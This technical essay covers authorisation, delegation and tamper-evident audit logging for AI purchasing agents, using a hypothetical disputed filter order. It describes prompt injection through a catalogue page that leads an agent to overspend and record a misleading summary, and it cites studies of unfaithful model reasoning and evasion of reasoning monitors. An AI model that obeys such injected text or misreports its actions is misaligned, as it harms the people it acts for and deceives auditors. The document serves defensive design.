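Ana's firm might let the purchasing agent spend €2,500 with any of three suppliers. The purchasing agent could then give the ordering agent €2,000 to spend with one of them. The ordering agent could pass on less than that, but it could never pass on €20,000, whatever instructions it read on a catalogue page. Something other than the agents has to check these limits at every step, or a misled agent can pass on more spending authority than it was given.

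A token exchange under RFC 8693 is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Ana withdraws her approval, the tokens that agents further down the chain already hold may keep working until they expire, unless the firm has built a way to pass the cancellation on. Issuing tokens with short lifetimes limits the damage.

Several people have proposed repairs to the delegation chain itself. RFC 8693 does not define how to preserve and validate a delegation path across successive exchanges, so one IETF draft sets out six profiles for doing this. In each profile, the chain is either declared or verified, and the recipient sees all of it, part of it or only the current actor. Disclosing the full chain helps an auditor but also shows a supplier how the customer organises its work. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*,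 argues that existing mechanisms suit a single organisation and a few hand-overs, but don't adequately express or limit authority that agents pass on repeatedly between companies.

Even a verified chain may not reflect how authority was delegated. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation among agents can branch and merge. A nested "act" field can hold only one predecessor at each level, so if a budget agent and a stock agent each authorise part of an order, it cannot record both at the same level.

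### Signed mandates

Some designers prefer to send the authority with the task, in a signed document that any recipient can check. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes one such document, called Human Delegation Provenance. For the filter order, the firm's issuing system would create a token that identifies Ana and states her intent in ordinary language, "order 40 filters at €50 each". Other fields can list the permitted tools and the maximum number of hand-overs. The issuer signs this first part, and nobody may change it afterwards.

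Each agent that takes on the job adds an entry, or hop, with its identifier, the time and a summary of the action. The signature on each hop covers the original signature and all the earlier hops. If someone later deletes the purchasing agent's hop, the signatures that follow no longer match. A recipient can check everything offline using the issuer's public key, the current time and an identifier for the current session.

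The mandate would preserve Ana's figure of 40, which the OAuth token does not, but it wouldn't stop the order for 400. The protocol checks the signatures, the expiry time, the session and the number and sequence of hops. It leaves the application to compare an action with the stated intent, and Dalugoda says explicitly that it records scope without enforcing it. An agent also can't pass on less authority than it received (attenuation), because a hop has no field for a smaller grant. To change the scope, the issuer has to create a new token linked to the old one, and the new scope may be wider.

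Another weakness of version 0.1 as evidence is that every signature uses the issuer's key. Separate keys for the agents are planned for version 0.2. A valid hop therefore proves that somebody with the issuer's key signed an entry naming the ordering agent, but not that the agent made the entry. If Ana's firm is the issuer, it could write and sign an entire new chain after a dispute began. A supplier would want to have received the mandate with the order, or at least to have a dated copy that the firm couldn't replace.

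Dalugoda has published the protocol as an Internet-Draft, along with a reference software kit in TypeScript. The security analysis is a mathematical argument that forging a mandate would require breaking a standard signature scheme or stealing the key. That is a sound basis for detecting altered mandates, but a firm can't use it to estimate how often agents will write misleading summaries.

Dalugoda describes a related design, UCAN, in which the receiving systems enforce the capabilities written into the chain. UCAN requires a particular kind of identity infrastructure. Another design, the Intent Provenance Protocol, makes agents check a central list of revoked tokens before every action. HDP avoids relying on such a list by using tokens that expire, after 24 hours by default, but a supplier checking a token offline at noon cannot tell that Ana cancelled it at eleven.

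### Why a click is not a grant

Many agents ask the user to confirm before making a purchase. Suppose the purchasing agent had displayed "Order 40 filters for €2,000?" and Ana had clicked "yes". The agent program would have displayed the button, received the click and logged it. The same program could then have sent an order for 400, because of a fault or tampering. The supplier would not have seen the prompt or Ana's answer.

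The AIMS draft therefore separates confirmation from authorisation. A click in the agent's own interface does not by itself "constitute authorization". The agent has to tie the click to a grant issued by an authorization server, which the agent can't write for itself. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the authorization server for permission, and that the server then contact Ana separately, for example through an app on her phone. If she approves, the server issues a token, and her approval appears in a record that the agent didn't write.

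If Ana approves a general request on her phone to let the purchasing agent place orders, her approval covers 400 filters as well as 40. For it to be useful in this dispute, the request has to show the quantity and price, the server has to keep a copy of the request, and the resulting token has to carry the same values to the supplier.

The phone procedure, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), also fits agents imperfectly. The AIMS draft acknowledges that it doesn't map well to cases where an agent needs confirmation partway through a task, and that more design work may be needed. Otsuka and colleagues argue that it cannot scale to the speed at which autonomous agents work. They are probably right about firms that would send every call to a phone. A firm that sends only purchases above, say, €1,000 would generate far fewer requests, and the filter order would still have needed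 confirmation.

### What NIST asked, and where its project stands

The concept paper that Booth and colleagues published in February 2026 for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked the public about most of these problems. Besides how to ensure non-repudiation and bind an agent's actions to human authorisation, it asked:

- how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action
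- how an agent might convey the intent of its actions
- how to handle authority delegated to an agent acting "on behalf of" someone
- how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when that person has to approve an action.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session held on 10 November. The NCCoE has put its summary of the responses on an online resource hub and reviews further comments on a rolling basis. Galluzzo still describes the demonstration project as "planned".

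In its blog post, which draws on the comments, NIST reports that businesses and identity vendors agree on giving each agent its own identity, tied to whoever operates it. Consumers are a harder case, because a shop has little control over the agents its customers use and may not be able to tell an agent from a person, especially if the customer has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for replacing passwords, is looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage.

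The project's scope leaves out much of the supplier's problem. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. The project won't initially cover external agents from untrusted sources. Ana's firm could use the eventual guidance to manage its purchasing agent, but the supplier receives calls from many customers' agents, which it doesn't control.

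### What a valid signature proves

Engineers often propose digital signatures for non-repudiation, and signatures settle some disputes. Ordinary access tokens are weak evidence because they are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The AIMS draft describes stronger methods in which the agent signs each request with its private key. In one, the signature covers the type of request, the address and a digest of the contents. If the purchasing agent signs its order this way, nobody between the firm and the supplier can change the quantity from 40 to 400 without invalidating the signature. A valid signature on an order for 400 therefore shows that the quantity was already 400 when somebody signed it with the agent's key.

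A signature doesn't identify who used the key. A thief may have copied it, or an administrator may have used it. Storing keys in dedicated hardware makes them harder to copy, and the AIMS draft recommends short-lived credentials so that a stolen one soon stops working. But the hardware will still sign a bad order if the legitimate program submits one.

Prompt injection exploits this. The AIMS draft forbids giving the language model access to any credentials, so an instruction hidden on a catalogue page can't trick the model into revealing the key. The instruction can still lead the model to propose an order for 400 filters, which the program will then sign as usual. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority for someone who has none. The attacker uses Ana's authority without obtaining her credentials, and the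 supplier's log correctly shows her agent acting for her.

Signed mandates have the same limit. Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol alone cannot detect when an injected instruction causes a legitimate agent to record a genuine hop with a misleading summary. The ordering agent could write "ordered filters as requested" beside an order for 400, and every signature would still be valid.

Ana could sign the authorisation herself with a key on her phone. Her signature would be much better evidence of what she wanted if the signed text said "40 filters, €2,000", because anyone could then compare it with the order. A signed "keep us stocked with filters" would be as vague as the unsigned version. Neither signature would show that she had read the message before she tapped "allow".

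## Choosing what to record for each call

To settle the dispute over the filters, an investigator needs at least the quantity Ana asked for, the quantity the agent ordered and the spending cap in force at the time. Signatures and tokens can't supply those facts if the system never recorded them, so someone has to choose which fields to record before the agent places its first order.

### Five things an auditor has to establish

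Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor must reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action and c is the context in which it took place. ν (nu) is the finding on whether the action complied with a stated rule, r is whoever was responsible, and σ (sigma) is whatever protects the record against alteration. Each element needs its own kind of evidence, which gives the paper its five dimensions.

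| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | Evidence in the filter order |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The order for 400, with its price and the supplier's reply |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened around the action, such as retries, blocked attempts and approvals | Any earlier failed order, and any approval |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a rule | The €2,500 cap and the €20,000 total |
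| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the program that made the call back to a person | The purchasing agent, then Ana |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has changed the record | Signatures, or other protection against edits |

The paper measures whether evidence exists separately from whether it is good enough to use. Suppose the agent searched the catalogue, checked stock, compared prices and placed the order. A log that mentions all four actions has an action coverage of 4/4. But if reconstructing the order requires the item, quantity, price, supplier and result, and the log records only the supplier and result, its fidelity for that action is 2/5, a gap that a firm would miss if it counted only log entries.

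Lifecycle coverage has a similar pair of measures, because a log that covers 90% of a job's phases may have missed one step or a thousand. Gaps are also ambiguous. A missing approval entry may mean that nobody approved the order or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but treat this as an open problem. They leave deployers to decide what scores are good enough.

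### How one missing field can block a rule

The paper's main formal result concerns rules that a computer can check. Let F be the set of fields that a rule π needs, and let S be the steps whose records could supply them. If any field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, then

π(L) = ⊥

where L is the audit record and ⊥ means that nobody can decide from that record whether the agent complied.

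Suppose Ana's firm has three rules: an order may not exceed the cap, the quantity must match the instruction, and the supplier must be on an approved list. If the log omits the cap, an auditor can't tell from it whether a €20,000 order broke the first rule, because a manager might have raised the cap to €25,000 the day before. If the log instead omits the quantity and the total, the auditor can check only the supplier rule.

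The proof is short because it assumes that checking a rule always requires every field the rule lists. That assumption is slightly too strict, since a single filter priced at €3,000 would break a €2,500 cap whatever the quantity. The result also applies only to the record being checked, and the supplier's copy of the order could contain the missing fields. Still, it is sound practice to write down the rules first, list the fields each one needs, and check that the log has them.

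### The 617 findings and the 8.3 milliseconds

Nian and colleagues support their case with two figures, both from tools they built. The first comes from Agent Audit, a scanner that examines code without running it. It reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It classed 269 of the findings as critical, and 64% of all the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

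None of those findings measures whether an auditor could reconstruct an action. The paper argues that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, and calls the result a lower bound on the problem. I doubt that the count is a lower bound. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated triage marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged deliberate features of the plug-in system. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but their 617 findings are not all confirmed defects. The scan also covered no commercial systems.

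The second figure, a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, comes from Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Aegis applies the deployer's rules to each proposed call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Over 1,000 calls, 99% of the delays were under 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

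The paper's abstract attributes the 8.3-millisecond delay to checking calls "with tamper-evident records". However, its breakdown of that measurement lists extracting the arguments, a network round trip, classification and rule evaluation, and does not mention signing. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format, puts signing at one to two milliseconds per record, so including it would probably change little. The delay also excludes the time a held call spends waiting for a person. The test shows that checking and recording calls need not slow an agent noticeably, but the researchers have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

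### Three lists of fields

Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields. Nine give the record's identifier, the time, the agent, its version, the session, the type of action, its details, the outcome, and a "trust level" for how strongly the agent has proved its identity. Two more link each record to the one before it. The twelfth states whether the system wrote the record before, during or after the action, which matters because a refusal logged only afterwards doesn't prove that a check blocked the action.

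The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues sets a shorter minimum centred on authorisation. Each deployment must record the agent, the user or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action, the decision on that action, the time, and an identifier for matching records across systems. It must also record any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access and its cause.

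*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses eight fields to follow an action from proposal to result: intent, policy evaluation, human approval, execution, effects, and the provenance of the context, the code and the delegation. The name "intent" is misleading because that field holds the call the model proposed, and Ana's request for 40 has no field of its own.

| Information | Agent Audit Trail | AIMS minimum | Agent Flight Recorder |
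|---|---|---|---|
| Person the agent acts for | No field | Yes, when there is one | Approver only |
| What that person asked for | Optional hash of the input | No field | No field |
| Arguments of the call | Hash only | "Action requested", with no set level of detail | In full, both as proposed and as sent |
| Rule checks | Outcome, with an optional policy reference | Authorisation decision | Each check, its verdict and the policy version |
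| Material the agent read | Optional hash of the input | No field | Sources, with a hash of each |
| Result of the call | Outcome category and a hash of the response | No field | Returned value, change or error |

The Flight Recorder's list would be the most useful in the filter dispute. It keeps the proposed call separate from the executed one, so it would show whether the model wrote 400 or the program turned 40 packs into 400 filters. AIMS would better connect the order to Ana.

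None of the three is a finished standard. Sharif's is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and no working group has adopted it. Its August 2026 version expires in February 2027. The AIMS list comes from the July version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which has since passed to a working group, so the fields may still change. The Flight Recorder is a research prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python.

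### Sharif's reading of the AI Act

Sharif presents the format as a way to meet the EU AI Act, but firms should not rely on the draft's account of the law. It gives August 2026 as the start date for the logging duty, although the Digital Omnibus had postponed that date the month before the draft's latest version came out. It also attributes to Article 12(2) a duty to follow recognised standards. That duty was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, but the adopted paragraph instead lists the purposes that logs must serve.

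The draft cites Article 12(1) in one passage and Article 12(3) in another for the six-month retention minimum, which is in Articles 19 and 26(6). Its compliance checklist also applies the minimum log contents for remote biometric identification to every high-risk system. It is doubtful that Sharif's format meets those requirements even for biometric systems, because the Act requires a log of the input data that produced a match and the format provides a hash of that data.

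The draft also misdescribes ISO/IEC 24970, the unfinished international standard on AI logging, as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems. The format is usable despite these mistakes, but a firm that adopts it would need to do its own legal check.

### A full record of the filter order

The record below combines the three lists and adds Ana's instruction. It assumes that a gateway run by the firm writes the record and that the model itself proposed 400.

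```
{
  "record_id": "rec-58213",
  "session_id": "ses-0917",
  "recorded_by": "gateway.firm.example",
  "previous_record_hash": "9f2c...",

  "reported_by_agent_program": {
    "instruction": "Reorder 40 filters at €50 each",
    "program_version": "2.1.0",
    "model_version": "model-2026-11",
    "standing_instructions": "purchasing-v14",
    "pages_read": [
      {"page": "supplier catalogue, filters", "hash": "41be..."}
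    ],
    "proposed_call": {
      "tool": "create_order",
      "item": "filter",
      "quantity": 400,
      "unit_price_eur": 50
    }
  },

  "established_by_gateway": {
    "agent": "spiffe://firm.example/purchasing-agent",
    "acting_for": "ana@firm.example",
    "permission": "orders.create",
    "token_hash": "c07a...",
    "order_cap_eur": 2500,
    "cap_approval": "approval-0312",
    "cap_check": "not configured",
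    "human_approval": "none requested"
  },

  "sent_to_supplier": {
    "time": "2026-12-01T10:02:11.512Z",
    "item": "filter",
    "quantity": 400,
    "unit_price_eur": 50,
    "total_eur": 20000
  },

  "supplier_reply": {
    "time": "2026-12-01T10:02:11.894Z",
    "status": "accepted",
    "order_number": "S-20931"
  }
}
```

With this record, the firm can determine which of the three explanations accounts for the extra zero, or at least narrow them down. The proposed and sent quantities are both 400, so the program did not convert packs into single filters. The investigator would need a saved copy of the catalogue page to check it for a hidden instruction, and the hash would confirm that the copy was the right one. If the page was clean, the most likely explanation is a model error. The record also shows that nothing stopped the order because the gateway held the cap but had no check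 configured to apply it.

I split the record by origin because the gateway has to get Ana's message and the model's proposal from the agent program, so that part of the record is only as reliable as the program. An entry such as "none requested" is less ambiguous than a blank field.

A live system should save this record in two stages, writing everything except the supplier's reply before it sends the order and adding the reply when it arrives. If the program crashes in between, the firm still has evidence of the attempt. Sharif's draft requires high-risk systems to save a record before they make a payment, hand over to another agent, or take any action that changes something outside the agent.

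### Approvals and waivers

The entry "approval-0312" refers to a record of someone at the firm deciding that the agent could go live with a cap of €2,500. A log of API calls doesn't normally contain such decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording them in the same trail as the technical events. Its example is an imagined bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the bank investigates, it has to search email threads, tickets and configuration files to work out which version was running and who approved it.

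The design has three types of decision record. An approval authorises something, such as deploying a new version. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that testing was complete. Each record includes the person who made the decision, the reason for it, the systems it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents.

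A waiver could change the outcome of the investigation at Ana's firm. A manager might have raised the cap to €25,000 for the last week of November. If that waiver expired on 30 November, an order on 1 December was still over the limit. If it ran for another day, the order was within the cap but still contradicted Ana's instruction. Such decisions rarely change, so each call's record can refer to them by number instead of repeating them.

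Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that their audit trail is workable. The trail mostly covers a model's training, release and monitoring, so a firm would have to add records of individual tool calls. The library also doesn't make people record waivers they grant over the phone.

### Searching the records

Separate fields also make records easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial agent logs and planted failures in them. They then compared two ways of finding the relevant events, a text search of plain logs and a lookup of values in the Flight Recorder's fields, by measuring precision, the share of results that were relevant.

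In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for the safety check that had examined a destructive command returned 79 events, one of which was correct (a precision of 0.013). A text search to find out whether one agent had delegated the action to another returned all 13 delegation events, again with one correct (0.077). Field lookups had a precision of 1.0 on both questions and missed no correct events.

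The comparison favors the structured log. The researchers wrote the failures and the questions, ran the search test once, and used plain logging as the baseline instead of a mature audit system. They acknowledge that part of the improvement came from the search software. An investigator could also read 79 results in an afternoon, but could not recover a quantity that nobody logged. The text search failed more seriously on the question of how the events led to one another, scoring zero because the plain log had no links between them.

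### Should the log include the model's reasoning?

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The companion report to the Singapore research agenda advises developers to log this reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, arguing that it varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Sharif's format allows only an optional hash of the reasoning.

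The case for logging a model's reasoning depends partly on whether that reasoning reflects what produced the action, and often it doesn't. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

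*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025), however, found that reasoning text was much more revealing when a model could not complete the task without working through it in writing. Writing 400 instead of 40 takes no elaborate working, so the text is least dependable in cases like the filter order. Both studies used models that are now old, so the exact rates may have changed.

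I would still keep the reasoning where the contract allows it, in a restricted store and labelled as model output. If the reasoning includes a minimum order of 400, the investigator knows to look for that claim on the catalogue page. But the page may have influenced the order even if the reasoning never mentions it, so the firm still needs a copy of the model's input.

### Full arguments or hashes

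Sharif's format stores a hash of each call's arguments and keeps raw inputs and outputs out of the audit record. SHA-256, the usual hashing method, turns text of any length into 64 characters. Changing an order's quantity from 400 to 40 would produce a very different hash, but the quantity can't be read from either one.

Someone who already has a copy of the order can hash it and check whether the result matches the logged hash. Without a copy, an investigator could hash the order text with one quantity after another until a result matched, but only if they knew the rest of the original text exactly. If the log contains only the hash, then under the rule about missing fields, whether the order stayed within the spending cap is undecidable.

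The draft's own example records a £500 transfer by a payment agent but stores the transfer's arguments only as a hash. The amount is readable because the example also fills in an optional field meant for an action's estimated cost, but the payee doesn't appear anywhere in the record. Sharif lets firms keep the raw data in a separate system linked by record number, but doesn't require them to keep it.

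Hashes also protect privacy less than the draft implies. Anyone can hash a likely value and compare the result with the recorded hash, even though, as Sharif writes, the hash itself cannot be reversed. In the payment example, the visible part of the arguments hash matches the SHA-256 of the single character "2". That value is obviously a placeholder, but the hash of a phone number or a common name can be recognised in the same way. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents such guesses.

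It makes sense to store the filter order's item, quantity, price and total in readable form, since they reveal little about anyone and the firm's rules depend on them. For access tokens, the AIMS draft advises API operators to log an identifier or hash instead of the token itself, which a thief could use. The names inside the token, Ana's and the agent's, can go in separate fields.

### Personal data in the log

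Ana's name and message are personal data, and an agent that answers customers or reads medical files will collect far more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. This conflicts with logging everything in case it proves useful. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't develop a way to resolve it.

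The list of rules is a good starting point here too. A field is hard to justify if no rule, legal duty or foreseeable dispute depends on it. By that standard, the trail should include Ana's instruction but not the rest of her inbox, even if the agent read it while looking for her message. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail, with references to fuller logs that fewer people can open.

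The Flight Recorder encrypts the full content of each event and stores it separately from the main log, which keeps a hash of the content and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. Each event has its own key, so the firm could give an auditor the key to the filter order without revealing the other 999 events of that day. The auditor decrypts the content, hashes it and compares the hash with the one in the log.

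Encryption also lets a firm erase data from a log that nobody is supposed to edit. If the firm destroys the key, the content becomes unreadable while the log stays intact. In the Flight Recorder, however, the software calculates each event's key from a key shared by a whole batch, which held 100 events in most of the tests. Deleting one event's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can regenerate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the firm must destroy or replace the batch key. By the same logic, a firm that keeps the master secret could regenerate the batch key. A separate random key for each event would make erasure simpler, but the firm would have to store many more keys.

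Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. The remaining details may still identify someone, for example if only one employee used the agent that morning. The right to erasure also has exceptions, including data an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. Ana's firm could probably keep the order record while the €20,000 was in dispute.

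Sharif's alternative is to replace the deleted record with a tombstone record. The tombstone keeps the original record's identifier, time, hash and links to neighbouring records, and adds the time of the deletion and the reason for it. Without the hash, a program checking the sequence would report the missing content as tampering.

An administrator who wanted to hide the order for 400 could replace its record with a tombstone citing a privacy request, and the checking program would accept it. The firm should therefore require a second person to approve each deletion and keep that approval, with a reference to the request, where the administrator can't change it.

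## Making alteration of the records detectable

On many systems, an administrator could hide the order for 400 filters just by editing the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents write to a simple JSON file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Nian and colleagues surveyed existing approaches to auditing agents and found only two with any protection against undetected changes.

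### Keeping the log out of reach

An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log. Linux can mark a file as append-only, which lets programs add lines but not change old ones. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends similar storage for agents that only the runtime, the program that runs the agent, can write to. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) puts both the log and the key that signs it where the agent's tools can't access them. If the gateway at Ana's firm keeps the log this way, a hidden instruction on a catalogue page can't make the purchasing agent erase the record of its order.

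An administrator can still remove the append-only mark. Write-once storage is stronger because the medium itself doesn't allow changes. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version of their 1999 article *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one, which takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They note that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

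Write-once disks give a firm's own auditors good protection against altered logs. They are less convincing to a supplier, because the firm owns the disks and could write a false log to a new one and destroy the original.

### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so a change to one entry no longer fits the next. Sharif gives the formula for record N as

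prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS (JSON Canonicalization Scheme) is a standard way of ordering and formatting a record's fields, so that different programs get the same hash for the same record. SHA-256 produces the hash, and "hex" writes it as hexadecimal text. The first record has no predecessor, so its field for the previous record's hash is empty.

Here is a chain of four entries from the filter order, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

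| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks for 40 filters | none | 5d1e |
| 2 | The spending cap is €2,500 | 5d1e | a83c |
| 3 | The gateway sends an order for 400, total €20,000 | a83c | 17f0 |
| 4 | The supplier accepts the order | 17f0 | c942 |

Suppose an administrator changes the cap in entry 2 to €25,000 to make the order look authorised. Entry 2 now hashes to 3b77, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, a83c, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 can be detected the same way.

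But calculating a hash requires no secret. An administrator who controls the whole file can put 3b77 into entry 3, recalculate that entry's hash and put the result into entry 4, which gives a new final hash, say 6d21. Every link then matches, so the false log passes the check. The forgery can be detected only if somebody else has kept one of the original hashes from entry 2 onwards. If the firm had emailed c942 to the supplier on the afternoon of the order, the supplier could show that the log had changed since then.

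### Signatures and who holds the key

Sharif's format lets the agent sign each record with its private key. An intruder who can edit the file can't re-sign the altered entries without stealing the key or otherwise gaining use of it.

Whoever holds the signing key can still rewrite the record, as with Dalugoda's mandates. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares schemes that issue signed receipts for agents' actions, and in several of them the key is on the operator's side. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above hash-chained ones because a third party can verify a signature without relying on the original system. That ranking makes sense for tampering by outsiders, but it means little in a dispute between Ana's firm and its supplier if the firm holds the key. The signature helps once the supplier has a signed copy of the final hash, because the firm can't easily deny having issued it.

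Schneier and Kelsey limited the value of a stolen key by changing it after every entry. The recording machine shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for entry j, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so an intruder who seizes the machine after entry 4 finds A₅ but can't work out the earlier keys. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the first, so it will detect the gap when it next communicates with the seized machine. The method is mainly a defence against intruders, since a firm that secretly kept the first key could forge every entry.

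No method of this kind protects entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine records. If someone had seized the firm's gateway at 10:01, a minute before the order, the log could show an order for 40 with a valid chain and signature. The supplier's own record would be the evidence against it. Schneier and Kelsey treat the remaining exposure as an engineering choice about how often a machine sends its entries to the trusted machine. If intruders are expected to take over a machine every minute, it should send them at least that often, while one that is rarely attacked can wait longer.

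### Log validation at a cloud provider

Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies these ideas in CloudTrail, which logs API activity in a customer's account. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service hashes every log file it delivers. Each hour it lists those hashes in a digest file, which it signs with a private key that the customer doesn't hold. An administrator at Ana's firm could delete a log file but couldn't forge a digest that hid the deletion.

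Each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous one, so a missing digest can be detected. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the service issues a digest even for an hour with no activity, which lets a customer prove that CloudTrail delivered no log files in that hour. If an administrator switches validation off, the chain breaks, and the first digest after validation resumes has no link to an earlier one. A service disruption can also delay digests and make the chain look broken until AWS redelivers them, so not every break is suspicious.

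Turning the feature on produces the digests, but the customer has to run the validation. CloudTrail only covers calls to AWS's services, so the order sent to the filter supplier would need a separate log. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that the customer has to trust AWS, which doesn't help in a dispute with AWS. That objection has little force in a dispute between Ana's firm and the supplier, because AWS isn't a party to it.

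### Proving when the log existed

A timestamping authority dates a hash without seeing the data behind it. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out the usual procedure, RFC 3161, in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The firm sends the authority a hash, here c942. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result with a key it uses only for timestamps, and returns the signed token.

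The token proves that the log existed in that form by the time stamped on it, whatever weight a court later gives it. If the firm had the hash c942 stamped on 1 December, an administrator who forged the log on 3 December could not get a genuine token dated 1 December for the new hash, 6d21. The firm has to request tokens routinely, or the forger can throw the old token away and claim that the firm never requested one.

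A timestamp doesn't show that the log is true, or that it is the only version. A dishonest firm could prepare two logs on 1 December and have both stamped. The timestamping authority doesn't examine what the hash represents, and the protocol forbids it from naming the requester in the token, so nothing would connect the two logs.

Tokens can also become less trustworthy over time. If a thief obtains the authority's key, nobody can trust any token signed with it, even an old one, unless the authority has a record of the tokens it issued. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities as another remedy, and advise stamping old tokens again before the keys behind them become too weak. Hash functions can also weaken with time. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes SHA-1 as a reasonable choice in 1995 that researchers had broken by 2017. A broker that has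 to keep trading records for six years should plan for renewal.

### Short proofs from long logs

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to follow every link from that entry to a trusted hash. Crosby and Wallach estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a random event in a log of 80 million events. Their prototype arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree and needed 3 kilobytes for the same check.

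A Merkle tree hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. For the four entries in the filter log, with H for the hash function and ∥ for joining two values end to end:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∥ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄)

Suppose the supplier already holds the root and wants proof that entry 2 recorded a cap of €2,500. The firm sends entry 2 with h₁ and h₃₄. The supplier hashes entry 2, combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂, combines that with h₃₄, and compares the result with the root. The supplier doesn't need to see the text of the other entries.

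The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds one level. A million entries fit in a tree of 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes.

The tree can also show that entries have been added to a log without any earlier ones being changed or removed. If three more entries follow the original four, the new root combines the old root with a hash of the additions. With that hash, the supplier can confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. If someone had changed the cap in entry 2 to €25,000, the first four entries would have a different root, and the proof would fail.

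The proofs reveal alteration only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach define a log as tamper-evident only if someone audits it, because an operator who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

### Public logs and their witnesses

Certificate Transparency applied Merkle trees at the scale of the public web. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm a website's identity, and an authority that issues one to the wrong person lets that person impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency lists certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can look for any they didn't request. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. There is no agreed version for agents yet. *Notarized Agents* found in June 2026 that no draft from SCITT, the IETF's working group for transparency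 logs of supply chains, covered agents' tool calls.

The remaining weakness is a split view, in which the log's operator shows the supplier one history and the auditor another, and can produce valid proofs for both. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

A split view, in which the log's operator shows some clients a false version of the log, is hard to maintain because those clients will expect every later version to extend the false one. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that the operator has to keep up the deception forever, and that two clients can expose it by comparing the roots they received. The operator's signatures on both roots then make the deception hard to deny.

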